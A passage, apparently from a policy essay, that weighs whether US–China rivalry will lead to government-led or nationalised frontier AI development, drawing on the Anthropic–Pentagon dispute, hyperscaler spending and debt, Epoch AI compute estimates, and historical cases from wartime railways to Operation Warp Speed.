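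His essay can still be relevant to the prediction if people in power agree with it. He quotes David Sacks, whom he calls President Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion". If an official thinks state control would lose the race, the race gives him a reason to oppose state control, but his opposition matters only while he has influence.

### States use many things they don't own

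*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* (Tabarrok, 2024) is the most direct answer to Aschenbrenner. Tabarrok accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's argument, including that spending on AI, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms may each grow a hundredfold, that this would be enough for AGI, and that AGI would be essential to military competition. But he denies that a government takeover follows.

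He mainly compares AI to electricity. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it, and private companies supply much of it. He makes the same point about steel, explosives and computing. Governments buy all these things but are often not the largest customer. He regards nuclear weapons as the exception, because governments control an unusually large part of the work that goes into them.

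Tabarrok explains the pattern by which steps of production need to be secret. A B-2 bomber needs electricity and jet engines, but nobody can build one from those without the blueprints and the right engineers. A state can therefore leave the early steps open and guard only the last few. He thinks AI models may be a similar raw input, which armed forces would combine with secret data, plans and equipment. Armed forces already know how to guard those secrets, and can do so without running an industry.

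Events in February 2026 fit his account well. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. That same evening, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, according to Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*. The government had used AI in a war without owning the company that made it, and when it broke with that company, it found another seller within a day.

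Rivalry between companies makes this possible. Suppose each of three labs independently has a 30% chance of refusing a given military request. The chance that all three refuse is 0.3³, or 2.7%. In practice refusals may not be independent, because researchers at different labs share many objections, as the joint letter suggests.

Buying has its limits, however. jhallard expects a purchased model to fall behind newer ones within a quarter, so the armed forces would have to keep going back to the seller. A developer can also train a model to refuse some requests, and no contract term will remove those refusals. Robert Dees, a retired US Army general, argues that America can't fight an AI arms race on technology that it doesn't control (Dees (2026), in *A retired general’s warning*). But a government can meet that concern by directing the work of a company that stays private, which counts as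 the fifth rung of the ladder. The argument that states needn't own what they use is therefore good against nationalisation but weaker against a government-led project.

### What if the model itself is the weapon?

Tabarrok's argument depends on a wide gap between the model and the weapon, and in 2024 he could point to one. GPT-4 on its own solved about 2% of the tasks in a test of real software problems, while Devin, a product that adds extra software around a model, solved between 14% and 23%. That evidence is now out of date, because by this September a freely downloadable Chinese model could build complete software attacks by itself.

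In a comment on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that the gap was too narrow even then. At the AI start-up where the reader worked, a few engineers had built effective software of this kind within months. The reader thought the hard part was getting the chips and building a cluster to train the model, at a cost of perhaps $100 billion. A thief who copied the weights would skip that part, so a state that guarded only the last steps of production would protect only the easy ones.

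Tabarrok's argument holds better for some weapons than for others. For drone swarms, the model is one input among several, since an army also needs factories, sensors and explosives. But a capable general-purpose model is close to a finished weapon for someone who wants to break into a power company's network, because they need little else besides a computer and a target.

Even so, a state could control such a model without running the lab. It would need secure custody of the weights and a say over who uses them. The Cairo Review describes a step in this direction, when the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of a Mythos model, over a suspected way around its safeguards. Anthropic, which thought the model was ready for release, remained a private company throughout.

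The argument for a government-led project also needs the premise that the research is as dangerous as the model. If a few of the researchers' ideas would let a rival build the same model cheaply, guarding the weights won't be enough. The state would then want to control who works on the research, whom they talk to and what they publish, which comes close to the project that Aschenbrenner describes. If a rival would also need a vast cluster that it can't build, the state can guard the chips and the weights and leave the researchers in private companies.

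### Companies can resist

American companies have successfully challenged a presidential seizure in court. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts how steel companies sued after President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's mills in 1952. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman, even though the United States was fighting in Korea. But he had acted without authority from Congress, and Congress could pass a law authorizing a seizure.

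Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have had mixed results. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a case about a different rule. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

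Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (*Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, based on the court's record of reversing rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

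The dispute was still unsettled nearly nine months after the label. That is longer than the lead jhallard credits to American labs, so courts would protect a company in a race only if they suspended the government's action while they decided. A takeover would also require a greater power than the one disputed in this case. The Pentagon was refusing to do business with Anthropic but had not tried to run the company.

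The US Constitution makes it expensive for the government to seize AI companies openly. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of the major AI companies. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that this would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. Congress could still buy the companies at a fair price. The post also concedes that pressing companies to hand over shares, through regulation or subsidies, would be less obviously unconstitutional. The law may therefore do more to shift governments from seizure to pressure than to keep them out of AI development.

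Companies can lobby as well, and the race gives them a good argument. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, observes that this way of thinking treats any restraint on the companies as a threat to national security. NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, cites the global race in *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* as a reason for Washington not to take shares in them.

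The same argument can backfire, because if AI is a weapon in a war, officials may ask why private companies hold it. The Cairo Review's essay warns that lab leaders strengthen the case for state authority whenever they compare AI to nuclear arms. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the comparison, noting that his chips also run video games and medical imaging. Some leaders may not want to resist government control very hard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is uncomfortable with private companies building AI, though he would prefer joint governance to sole government control (Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*).

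The labs' economic weight also protects them from nationalisation. They have large contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers and energy suppliers, and jhallard expects that investors would value the whole industry less if the government showed it was willing to nationalise any one lab. But that weight could also lead to state control if a lab runs out of money, even without a foreign rival. A government that fears the wider damage can offer a rescue in return for seats on the board. The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author call for public ownership if investors abandon the leading labs (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*).

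### Control by degrees

The forecast of soft nationalisation accounts for these obstacles and still predicts that the state will gain a great deal of control. It also predicts that the US government probably won't merge the labs, mainly because officials could address most of their security concerns with less drastic measures. Officials would also fear losing the benefits of competition, and American policy has favoured markets since the 1980s. In addition, several labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, which have built their other products and plans around the same models.

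Those means fall into about a dozen families. In each, a government can start gently and go further:

| Area | Lighter lever | Heavier lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular reports on models and incidents | Officials stationed permanently inside the labs |
| Management | Government advisers | Approval or appointment of executives |
| Training | Notice of large training runs | Licences, or a ban above some size |
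| Compute | A register of advanced chips | State allocation or ownership of data centres |
| Staff | Security clearances | Limits on travel, or employment by the state |
| Ownership | A minority stake | A purchase of the whole company |

The US government would combine levers in response to events, so it would only tend to follow this order. Three hypothetical cases show the range of possible responses. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with enormous salaries, and the government stations officials in the labs, restricts travel by key staff and pays for joint research. In the second, China develops swarms of autonomous drones. The government responds with security clearances, seats on the labs' boards and permits for advanced chips, and requires the labs to devote substantial resources to military work. In the third, a biotechnology start-up finds that its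 AI makes lethal viruses easy to design. The government buys the company, takes over its staff and bans private research of that kind.

Only the third case ends in nationalisation, and it involves no foreign rival. In the other two, rivalry leads to more government control, but the companies stay in private hands. Because the cases are invented, they don't prove anything about how likely each outcome is, but they show that someone can expect a race to increase government control without expecting it to lead to nationalisation.

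The legal and financial obstacles look large while officials treat AI as an ordinary industry, but a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the future of civilisation could probably find the money and pass the laws. Officials are unlikely to become convinced overnight, however. In the meantime they would try less drastic measures, and the results would influence whether they went further. The forecast is therefore more reliable about the first steps towards government control than about how far it would eventually go.

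### Would soft nationalisation refute the claim or confirm it?

If by 2030 most American labs needed a permit for every large training run and every release, but set their own goals and funded their own work, development would still be private and the strong reading of the claim would be false. The weak reading could still be true, because rivalry with China might be the reason for the permits.

Calling development government-led whenever the state has the final say on the most important decisions is too loose, even though it would support the strong reading. Drug companies can't sell a new medicine in the United States without the government's approval, but few people would call their research a government project. Such a loose definition would also make the forecast very hard to get wrong.

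A government that used the heavier levers, however, by appointing a lab's executives, allocating its compute and directing its work, would have reached the fifth rung without buying a share. Soft nationalisation would then be hard to distinguish from Aschenbrenner's project, though the two forecasts would still differ over speed, secrecy and whether the labs merge.

The source of a lab's money may be the clearest difference between a lab the government regulates and one it controls. A lab that can fund its next model from ordinary customers and investors can obey many rules and still decide what to work on, but a lab that needs government funding will find it much harder to refuse the government's goals.

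## Can private investors keep paying for the largest AI systems?

Governments might end up in charge of AI because nobody else could afford it. Aschenbrenner seems to have expected something like this when he predicted that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars. Even *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, which rejects his conclusion, accepts that spending on AI may grow a hundredfold. Spending has grown greatly since both essays appeared in 2024, and so far companies and their investors have paid for it.

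### Venture capital and the technology companies

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. They helped the labs get started, but an ordinary venture deal is now much smaller than the cost of a data centre. The first late-October venture deal listed in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) is $150 million for a Texan maker of rocket motors, an amount Amazon spends on buildings and equipment in about four hours.

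The largest technology companies have much more to spend. They invest in labs directly and build the data centres that labs rent. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending of four of them, meaning what they pay for buildings, machines and other lasting equipment. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year have risen since January:

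| Company | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this money has little to do with frontier AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and many cloud customers only want to run a website or store records.

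The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, also fell to $62 billion over the latest 12 months, from $209 billion a year before. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than this year. That increase is over four times their free cash flow for the latest 12 months, so they would have to earn a great deal more or borrow.

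Shareholders have begun to object, though it is unclear exactly what they object to. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value, or about $500 billion, in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Chittum reports that growth in its search business had slowed, so the fall wasn't purely a reaction to AI spending. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after its own results that week.

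### Debt

Until this year, the big technology companies could pay for most of their building from their own cash, but now they borrow heavily. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to a November report from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, summarised in Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (2026). Such debt made up about 31% of this year's investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6%. (Rating agencies consider investment-grade borrowers unlikely to default.) EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports a lower market estimate, which defines AI debt differently.

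The companies have also made promises that don't count as debt. Meta, for example, is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas. Other investors are supplying the rest, and Meta will pay rent once the buildings are ready. The Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that have yet to start at seven large companies. It found a further $2 trillion or more in guarantees and in contracts that oblige a company to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. These sums fall due over many years, so they can't simply be added to the debt, but they commit the companies to keep paying even if demand is lower than expected.

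董's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* reports, using Bloomberg data, that Amazon has become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer this year, ahead of France and Britain. That ranking must exclude the US Treasury. Lenders are asking for higher returns, and some American data-centre developers with investment-grade ratings have had to offer yields as high as 7.2%. In October, investors dumped the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power to companies such as Meta, because they were worried about its debts.

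Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI development. He manages bond investments, which may incline him to this view, but the companies' shrinking cash flow supports it. If credit ran short, weaker borrowers would probably start building more slowly long before the strongest companies ran out of money.

### What customers pay

Investors put up money because they expect revenue from customers to repay it. Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Amazon's cloud business received $46 billion of that, and Google's grew by 103% in a year. Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded what the company could supply.

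So businesses paid all the world's cloud providers less in that quarter than four companies spent on buildings and equipment. The equipment lasts for years, so this gap isn't alarming by itself. Google expects its servers to be useful for six years, so a $60,000 server has to earn back about $10,000 a year, plus the cost of running it. A company can therefore spend far more than it earns for a while and still make a profit. After six years of spending at the same rate, however, its new servers will only replace old ones, so its revenue must have caught up with its spending by then.

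The revenue figures also make the industry look somewhat stronger than it is. A technology company may invest in a lab that then spends the money on the investor's cloud service. The Bank of England has warned that such circular financing can hide who bears the risk. Some AI products still lose money. Meta has told investors that its Muse AI is very expensive to run, and that the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

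### The stock market

Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic enlarged the offering because demand for the shares was high. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

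Anthropic sold only about 5% of itself in the offering. It could sell more later, though perhaps on worse terms, because many investors already fear a bubble. The sale is strong evidence that a leading lab didn't need government money in November 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because the $81 billion raised would cover only about five weeks of combined capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta.

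### What could a government spend?

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual benchmarks for a large national effort. Berg and Ho (2025) scale both to today's US economy in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US output in its most expensive year, which would be about $122 billion now. NASA took about 0.8% at the height of Apollo, or $244 billion now. The 0.8% figure is twice the share Chessen and Martell gave for Apollo, probably because Berg and Ho use the peak year and count all of NASA's spending.

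| Spending | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Four technology companies, 2026 forecast | $720–740 billion | 2.4% |
| NASA at Apollo's peak, scaled to today | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Amazon alone, 2026 forecast | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak, scaled to today | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's share offering | $81 billion | 0.3% |

The shares are based on US output of $30.5 trillion, the figure Berg and Ho used in July 2025. The economy has grown since then, but 5% more output would raise the Manhattan Project's figure by only $6 billion.

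The four companies are spending about six times as much as the Manhattan Project would cost at its peak, and three times as much as Apollo. The money goes to more than one goal, and some of the data centres are abroad. But even if only a sixth of it went to frontier AI, that would match the Manhattan Project's peak. Private companies can therefore already pay for AI development on that scale without a government.

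A government could spend far more than those two programmes cost, since neither came close to exhausting what the United States could afford. But a tenfold increase in the four companies' spending would come to $7.3 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of US output. By comparison, companies, banks and governments around the world raised $6.61 trillion through bonds in the first ten months of 2026, according to Bloomberg. Private investors almost certainly couldn't pay for a tenfold increase within a few years, and a government could do so only by taxing and borrowing as if it were fighting a major war. Another hundredfold increase would cost more than the whole US economy produces.

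The argument from cost is therefore most plausible in a middle range, perhaps two to five times what the companies spend today, where investors might stop funding AI development but a determined government might continue. Governments would have some of the same trouble raising money, however. Several are running larger deficits, and yields on some US Treasury bonds recently reached their highest level since 2002.

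### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho also ask how much computing power a US project could assemble by the end of 2027. They assume that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's AI chips and spends about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They take money and political support for granted to focus on the physical limits, and they don't predict that such a project will happen.

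They estimate the computing power in two ways. The first starts with a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it for hardware. They assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and that the chips run for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The second projects Nvidia's sales and adds up the chips that would be in the United States. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit) and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

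The main figure is 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest training run at the time. At the rate training runs were then growing, developers would have reached that size about two years later.

Running all those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. A power station of more than 3 gigawatts normally takes about five years to build. But companies were already planning to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho think the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They estimate that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, which is small compared with the cost of the chips.

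Berg and Ho's second method requires about $230 billion of hardware spending a year, a figure they reach by extending the trend in what American companies were already buying. The government would add relatively little money, but it would add the power to put everyone's chips to work on a single model. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, or about a year of progress at the usual rate of growth.

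Private spending has since exceeded their projection. Google spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking. If the other three companies divided their capital spending similarly, the four would spend about $475 billion on this equipment this year, twice the average that Berg and Ho assumed. A merged project might now have more chips than they estimated, although higher prices would account for some of the extra spending.

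The estimate comes with caveats that matter as much as the total. A government would be most likely to start such a project during a crisis, and a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the project needed them. Researchers also need time for experiments and trial runs before they can safely commit to a model hundreds of times larger, and more chips won't remove all of that delay. The estimate also gives little indication of whether a merged lab would have good ideas for using the computing power.

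### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme that a department official likened to the Manhattan Project. The programme had no defined budget when the White House announced it in November 2025. In July 2026, federal agencies committed more than $5 billion to it and chose 278 projects from over 5,000 applications (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

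The US government's $5 billion programme for AI in scientific research will pay for research awards, specialised datasets and research facilities, among other things (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The money comes from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and total federal spending on research is due to fall in 2027. So the government is moving much of this money from one kind of science to another.

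Genesis isn't a government-led frontier project, because the government is directing scientists who use AI, not the labs that build the leading models. Its budget is also too small for one. Spread evenly, $5 billion would give each project about $18 million, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend $5 billion in two and a half days. Genesis could still grow into one, since it gives the Energy Department experience of running AI projects, but it would need a different purpose and far more money.

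### Why greater value attracts both investors and the state

Private money for the largest AI systems runs out only if costs rise faster than the profits a company can hope to keep. Developers spend more because they expect the resulting systems to be worth more, and investors can expect the same. People who expect AI to outgrow private finance often overlook this expected rise in value.

Suppose a new system costs C to build, has a probability p of working, and would earn its owner profits of X if it did. Ignoring interest and risk aversion, private investors will pay for it when pX > C. A government may also care about a security benefit S that no company can sell, such as deterring an attack, so it would want the system built when p(X + S) > C.

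Suppose the system costs $500 billion and has a 50% chance of working. If success would bring profits of $1.2 trillion, investors expect to get back $600 billion and will pay for it. If success would bring only $800 billion, they expect $400 billion and won't fund the system alone. A government that valued the security benefit of a working system at $400 billion would still want it, and could cover the $100 billion shortfall with a contract. The contract would pay a fifth of the cost, and the company could remain in charge. If the profits would be only $300 billion, the government would have to provide $350 billion, and would do so if it valued the security benefit at more than $700 billion. It would then be paying most of the cost and would surely want to set the goals, which is the fifth rung of the ladder.

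A race can make a government-led project more or less likely. Rival companies push prices down, and cheap Chinese models push them down further, so X falls. If the rival is a foreign state, S rises. Both changes make a government-led project more likely. But companies that fear a rival are also willing to spend on systems that promise little new profit, to protect their existing business. Google, for example, has to worry that AI will replace its search engine whether or not it builds the AI. For now, this fear seems to be bringing in more private money than price competition drives away.

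As the labs become more valuable, governments also become more interested in them. A government might want a share of the profits, as the talk of equity stakes suggests, or control over a military advantage. Either could be a reason for a takeover even if private investors can fund the labs without government help.

### What would bring the state in?

A market crash is the most obvious way private funding could fail. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports a warning from Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, that weak returns on AI could cause a large fall in share prices. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey of 23 people at banks, funds and advisory firms, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in May. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, says investors may sell in a panic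 because they can't tell where the losses will fall.

A crash wouldn't necessarily put the government in charge. The Federal Reserve compares today's building with the broadband boom of the late 1990s. When that boom ended, many telecom companies went bankrupt, but the US government didn't take over their networks. Officials might see less reason to direct AI if investors had just lowered their estimate of its value. The government would be most likely to step in if private funding ran out while AI was still improving quickly and China was still building. The largest American banks also have close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data centres and related businesses, which would give officials a second reason to act.

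Before matters went that far, a lab or data-centre developer might ask for a public guarantee, a promise that the government will repay the lenders if the borrower can't. The strongest technology companies now do something similar for weaker ones by promising to rent a data centre for many years. If lenders began to doubt even those companies, the federal government would be one of the few large enough guarantors left. A guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points would save the borrower $2 billion a year and cost the government nothing unless the borrower failed. But taxpayers would share the risk, and officials could reasonably ask for a say in how the company spent the money. That would be soft nationalisation, though the company's investors would still be paying for most of the work.

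Even a well-funded lab also depends on suppliers having enough chips and energy to sell. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue until 2030, but lists chip shortages, energy shortages, a change in investors' mood and strict regulation among the most credible reasons it might not. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late. A government can respond to such shortages in ways investors can't, such as ordering suppliers to serve one customer first or requisitioning electricity from existing plants.

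A government could use those powers to help private labs, by approving power lines faster or giving the labs' orders priority, and leave the labs in control. Pooling resources would be harder to avoid if there were only enough chips or electricity for one very large system. Someone would have to decide which lab built it, and the losing labs would be unlikely to accept that decision from a competitor.

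## What do past technologies and simulation exercises suggest?

After the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, American railway companies set up a board to run their competing lines as one system. But each company still wanted the most profitable traffic, antitrust law discouraged them from sharing it, and government agencies marked so many shipments as urgent that the label no longer showed which should go first. Loaded wagons piled up near the eastern ports. In December, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a law Congress had passed the year before, and put his treasury secretary in charge.

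The railways' owners kept their shares, and the government paid them rent based on the companies' earlier profits. The treasury secretary wanted to keep the railways for another five years after the war, but Congress handed them back in March 1920. By then the government had lost more than $1 billion on them.

### Five more cases

In the Second World War the US government got the aircraft it wanted while mostly leaving the manufacturers to run themselves. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year from an industry that had made a few thousand the year before. The government set targets, rationed aluminium and paid for most of the new factories, many of which it owned and leased to the companies. The companies designed the planes and ran the production lines, and in 1944 they built about 96,000. When Brewster, a maker of naval aircraft, fell far behind on its orders in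 1942, the Navy seized it, replaced its managers and returned it within weeks.

No company was building an atomic bomb when the US government began funding research on one. The idea came from university physicists, some of them refugees who feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and the same fear led the government to get involved. The Army took charge in 1942, and companies such as DuPont built and operated plants that the government owned. Germany decided against a large bomb programme at about the same time. Allied investigators worked this out in late 1944, but the American project continued under government control, and in 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission a monopoly on the materials for bombs.

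The Apollo program began as a response to Soviet successes in space. President John F. Kennedy proposed the Moon landing in May 1961, six weeks after Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. NASA, a civilian agency, planned the work and spent about 90% of its money on contractors. Congress was cutting NASA's budget before the first landing in 1969, and the last crew left the Moon in 1972. NASA now pays private companies such as SpaceX for transport into orbit.

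Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met exchange secret messages, which makes online shopping and banking possible. The Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976. British intelligence had discovered it a few years earlier and kept it secret until 1997, but that didn't stop the Americans from finding it too. Leung recounts in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019), an Oxford doctoral thesis, that in 1977 the NSA told an official at the National Science Foundation that it had exclusive legal control over research on cryptography. He challenged this, and the agency settled for reviewing grant proposals. It later tried export controls, secrecy orders on patents, and lobbying for weaker standards. Companies won looser export rules in the 1990s and have since mostly resisted demands to decrypt their customers' data.

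The last case is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. From May 2020 the health and defence departments paid several companies at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Moderna took federal money for development. Pfizer declined it but accepted an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. Regulators authorised both vaccines that December.

| Case | Who led at the start | What brought the state in | Who owned and directed the work | What happened afterwards |
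|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, First World War | Private companies | War, and rivals who couldn't coordinate | Private owners; the state ran the lines | Back to the companies after 26 months |
| Aircraft, Second World War | Private companies | A need for far more planes | Companies designed and built; the state set targets and owned many factories | Orders collapsed; makers stayed private and sold to the military |
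| Atomic bomb | University physicists | Fear of a German bomb | The state owned and directed; contractors ran the plants | A state monopoly, with private nuclear power from the 1950s |
| Apollo | The state | Soviet successes in space | NASA directed; private contractors built | The programme ended; NASA later bought from private launch firms |
| Public-key cryptography | University researchers | Fear of losing access to foreign messages | Researchers and companies | Companies spread it worldwide |
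| Operation Warp Speed | Drug companies and public researchers | A pandemic | Companies owned the vaccines; the state chose what to fund and bought the doses | Ordinary commercial sales from 2023 |

### What separates the takeovers from the rest

The state directed much of the work in five of the six cases. That fraction is no guide to AI, because the list consists mostly of large state projects, which are the ones people remember. The circumstances that went with state control are more useful to examine.

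| Case | Major war | No real private market | State the main buyer | A secret the state could keep | Did the state direct the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Aircraft | Yes | Nearly | Yes | For some designs | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | Yes | For a few years | Yes |
| Apollo | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public-key cryptography | No | No | No | No | No |
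| Operation Warp Speed | No, but an emergency | No | Yes, for the first doses | No | Partly |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Not between the racing states | No | No | Partly | No |

Wherever the state directed the work, there was a major war or the state was the main buyer. Neither was true of cryptography. Secrecy matters less to whether the state takes charge than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests, since the state ran railways and a Moon programme openly. Secrecy may better explain why the state kept control of nuclear weapons afterwards.

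Six cases are too few to show which condition determines the outcome. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and some tend to occur together. For example, if there is no private market, the state is almost certain to be the main buyer.

Frontier AI doesn't clearly meet any of the four conditions. The United States and China are not at war, and the Pentagon is one customer among many. A company with good enough security can keep its model weights secret, but methods spread, and Chinese developers have been following within months. But a war over Taiwan would meet the first condition, and a collapse in private funding might leave the government as the main buyer.

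Another difference is that companies are already developing AI, whereas nobody but the state was going to pay for a bomb in the 1940s or a Moon landing in the 1960s. It is hard to imagine either programme on that scale without a feared rival, so both are good evidence for the weak reading, that a race makes a government-led project more likely. But neither had a private alternative, so they are poor evidence for the strong reading, which compares a government project with private development.

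The railways are the most relevant precedent for a takeover of the AI labs, because they are the only one of these cases in which the state took over the whole of a thriving private industry. They show that a government can do this within days during a war if a law already allows it. The owners kept their property and later got the business back. Unlike tracks and locomotives, however, AI researchers can resign after a takeover.

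### Leung's study of states, companies and researchers

Jade Leung's thesis draws on history more systematically. She studied what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have very many uses and could bring great wealth and affect national security. She rated seven candidates on economic value, relevance to security and breadth of use, and chose the three that scored highest overall: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. For each, she followed the American government, companies and researchers from the early science to a mature industry, and recorded what each group wanted, what it could use to get it and what held it back.

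All three cases followed the same broad pattern. The government was an important early funder, but companies later overtook it in both spending and the ability to turn research into products. The government came to depend on technology it no longer made. As it grew more worried about security, it used the law, above all export controls, to keep the technology away from adversaries. Researchers lost influence as companies funded more of their work.

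The exceptions are the most relevant to AI. Aerospace companies, including newer ones such as SpaceX, relied heavily on government contracts, and the government kept much more power over aerospace than over biotechnology or cryptography. This fits the pattern in the six cases, where the government usually had control when it was the main buyer. A technology's origin also mattered. The government put military strength and security first from the beginning in technologies that started as defence projects, but only later in those that started as civilian ones. Leung counts AI as civilian in origin.

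In 2019 she used the pattern to make three predictions, which can now be compared with events.

| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The US government will use tools such as export controls on AI | Right about the tool, but the government has since scrapped one chip rule and allowed some sales to China |
| AI companies will split into those that work with the military and those that refuse | Partly right: Anthropic refused some uses, and OpenAI signed a Pentagon deal the same day the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic |
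| Researchers will lose influence | Unclear: they still sign letters and command enormous salaries, but their objections have not kept the military from getting AI |

Her second prediction was that the willing sellers would be less visible companies, such as traditional defence contractors, but OpenAI is highly visible. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly on either side of the split, since it objected to two particular uses but otherwise supplied the military.

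None of the three technologies Leung studied ended in a government takeover. The government became a customer and a regulator, which is well below the fifth rung on the ladder of involvement. This is only modest evidence against the strong reading, because Leung left out nuclear technology, the clearest case of state control. She excluded it because she rated its breadth of use as low, although she rated it high on the other two measures. That is a good reason if AI resembles electricity more than it resembles a bomb. But anyone who expects a takeover thinks the resemblance to the bomb is what matters, and a study that omits nuclear technology can't show that they are wrong.

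She also built her model partly from intuition and refined it as she worked through the cases, so its good fit with them is weaker evidence than it seems. She acknowledges that tension between the United States and China, the exception that would matter most here, might let the government marshal its companies far more successfully than her model predicts.

### The bomb or the Moon landing?

The nuclear comparison has nonetheless become the usual one. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that the analogy is misdirecting policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of it: who has command, how safety works, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself.

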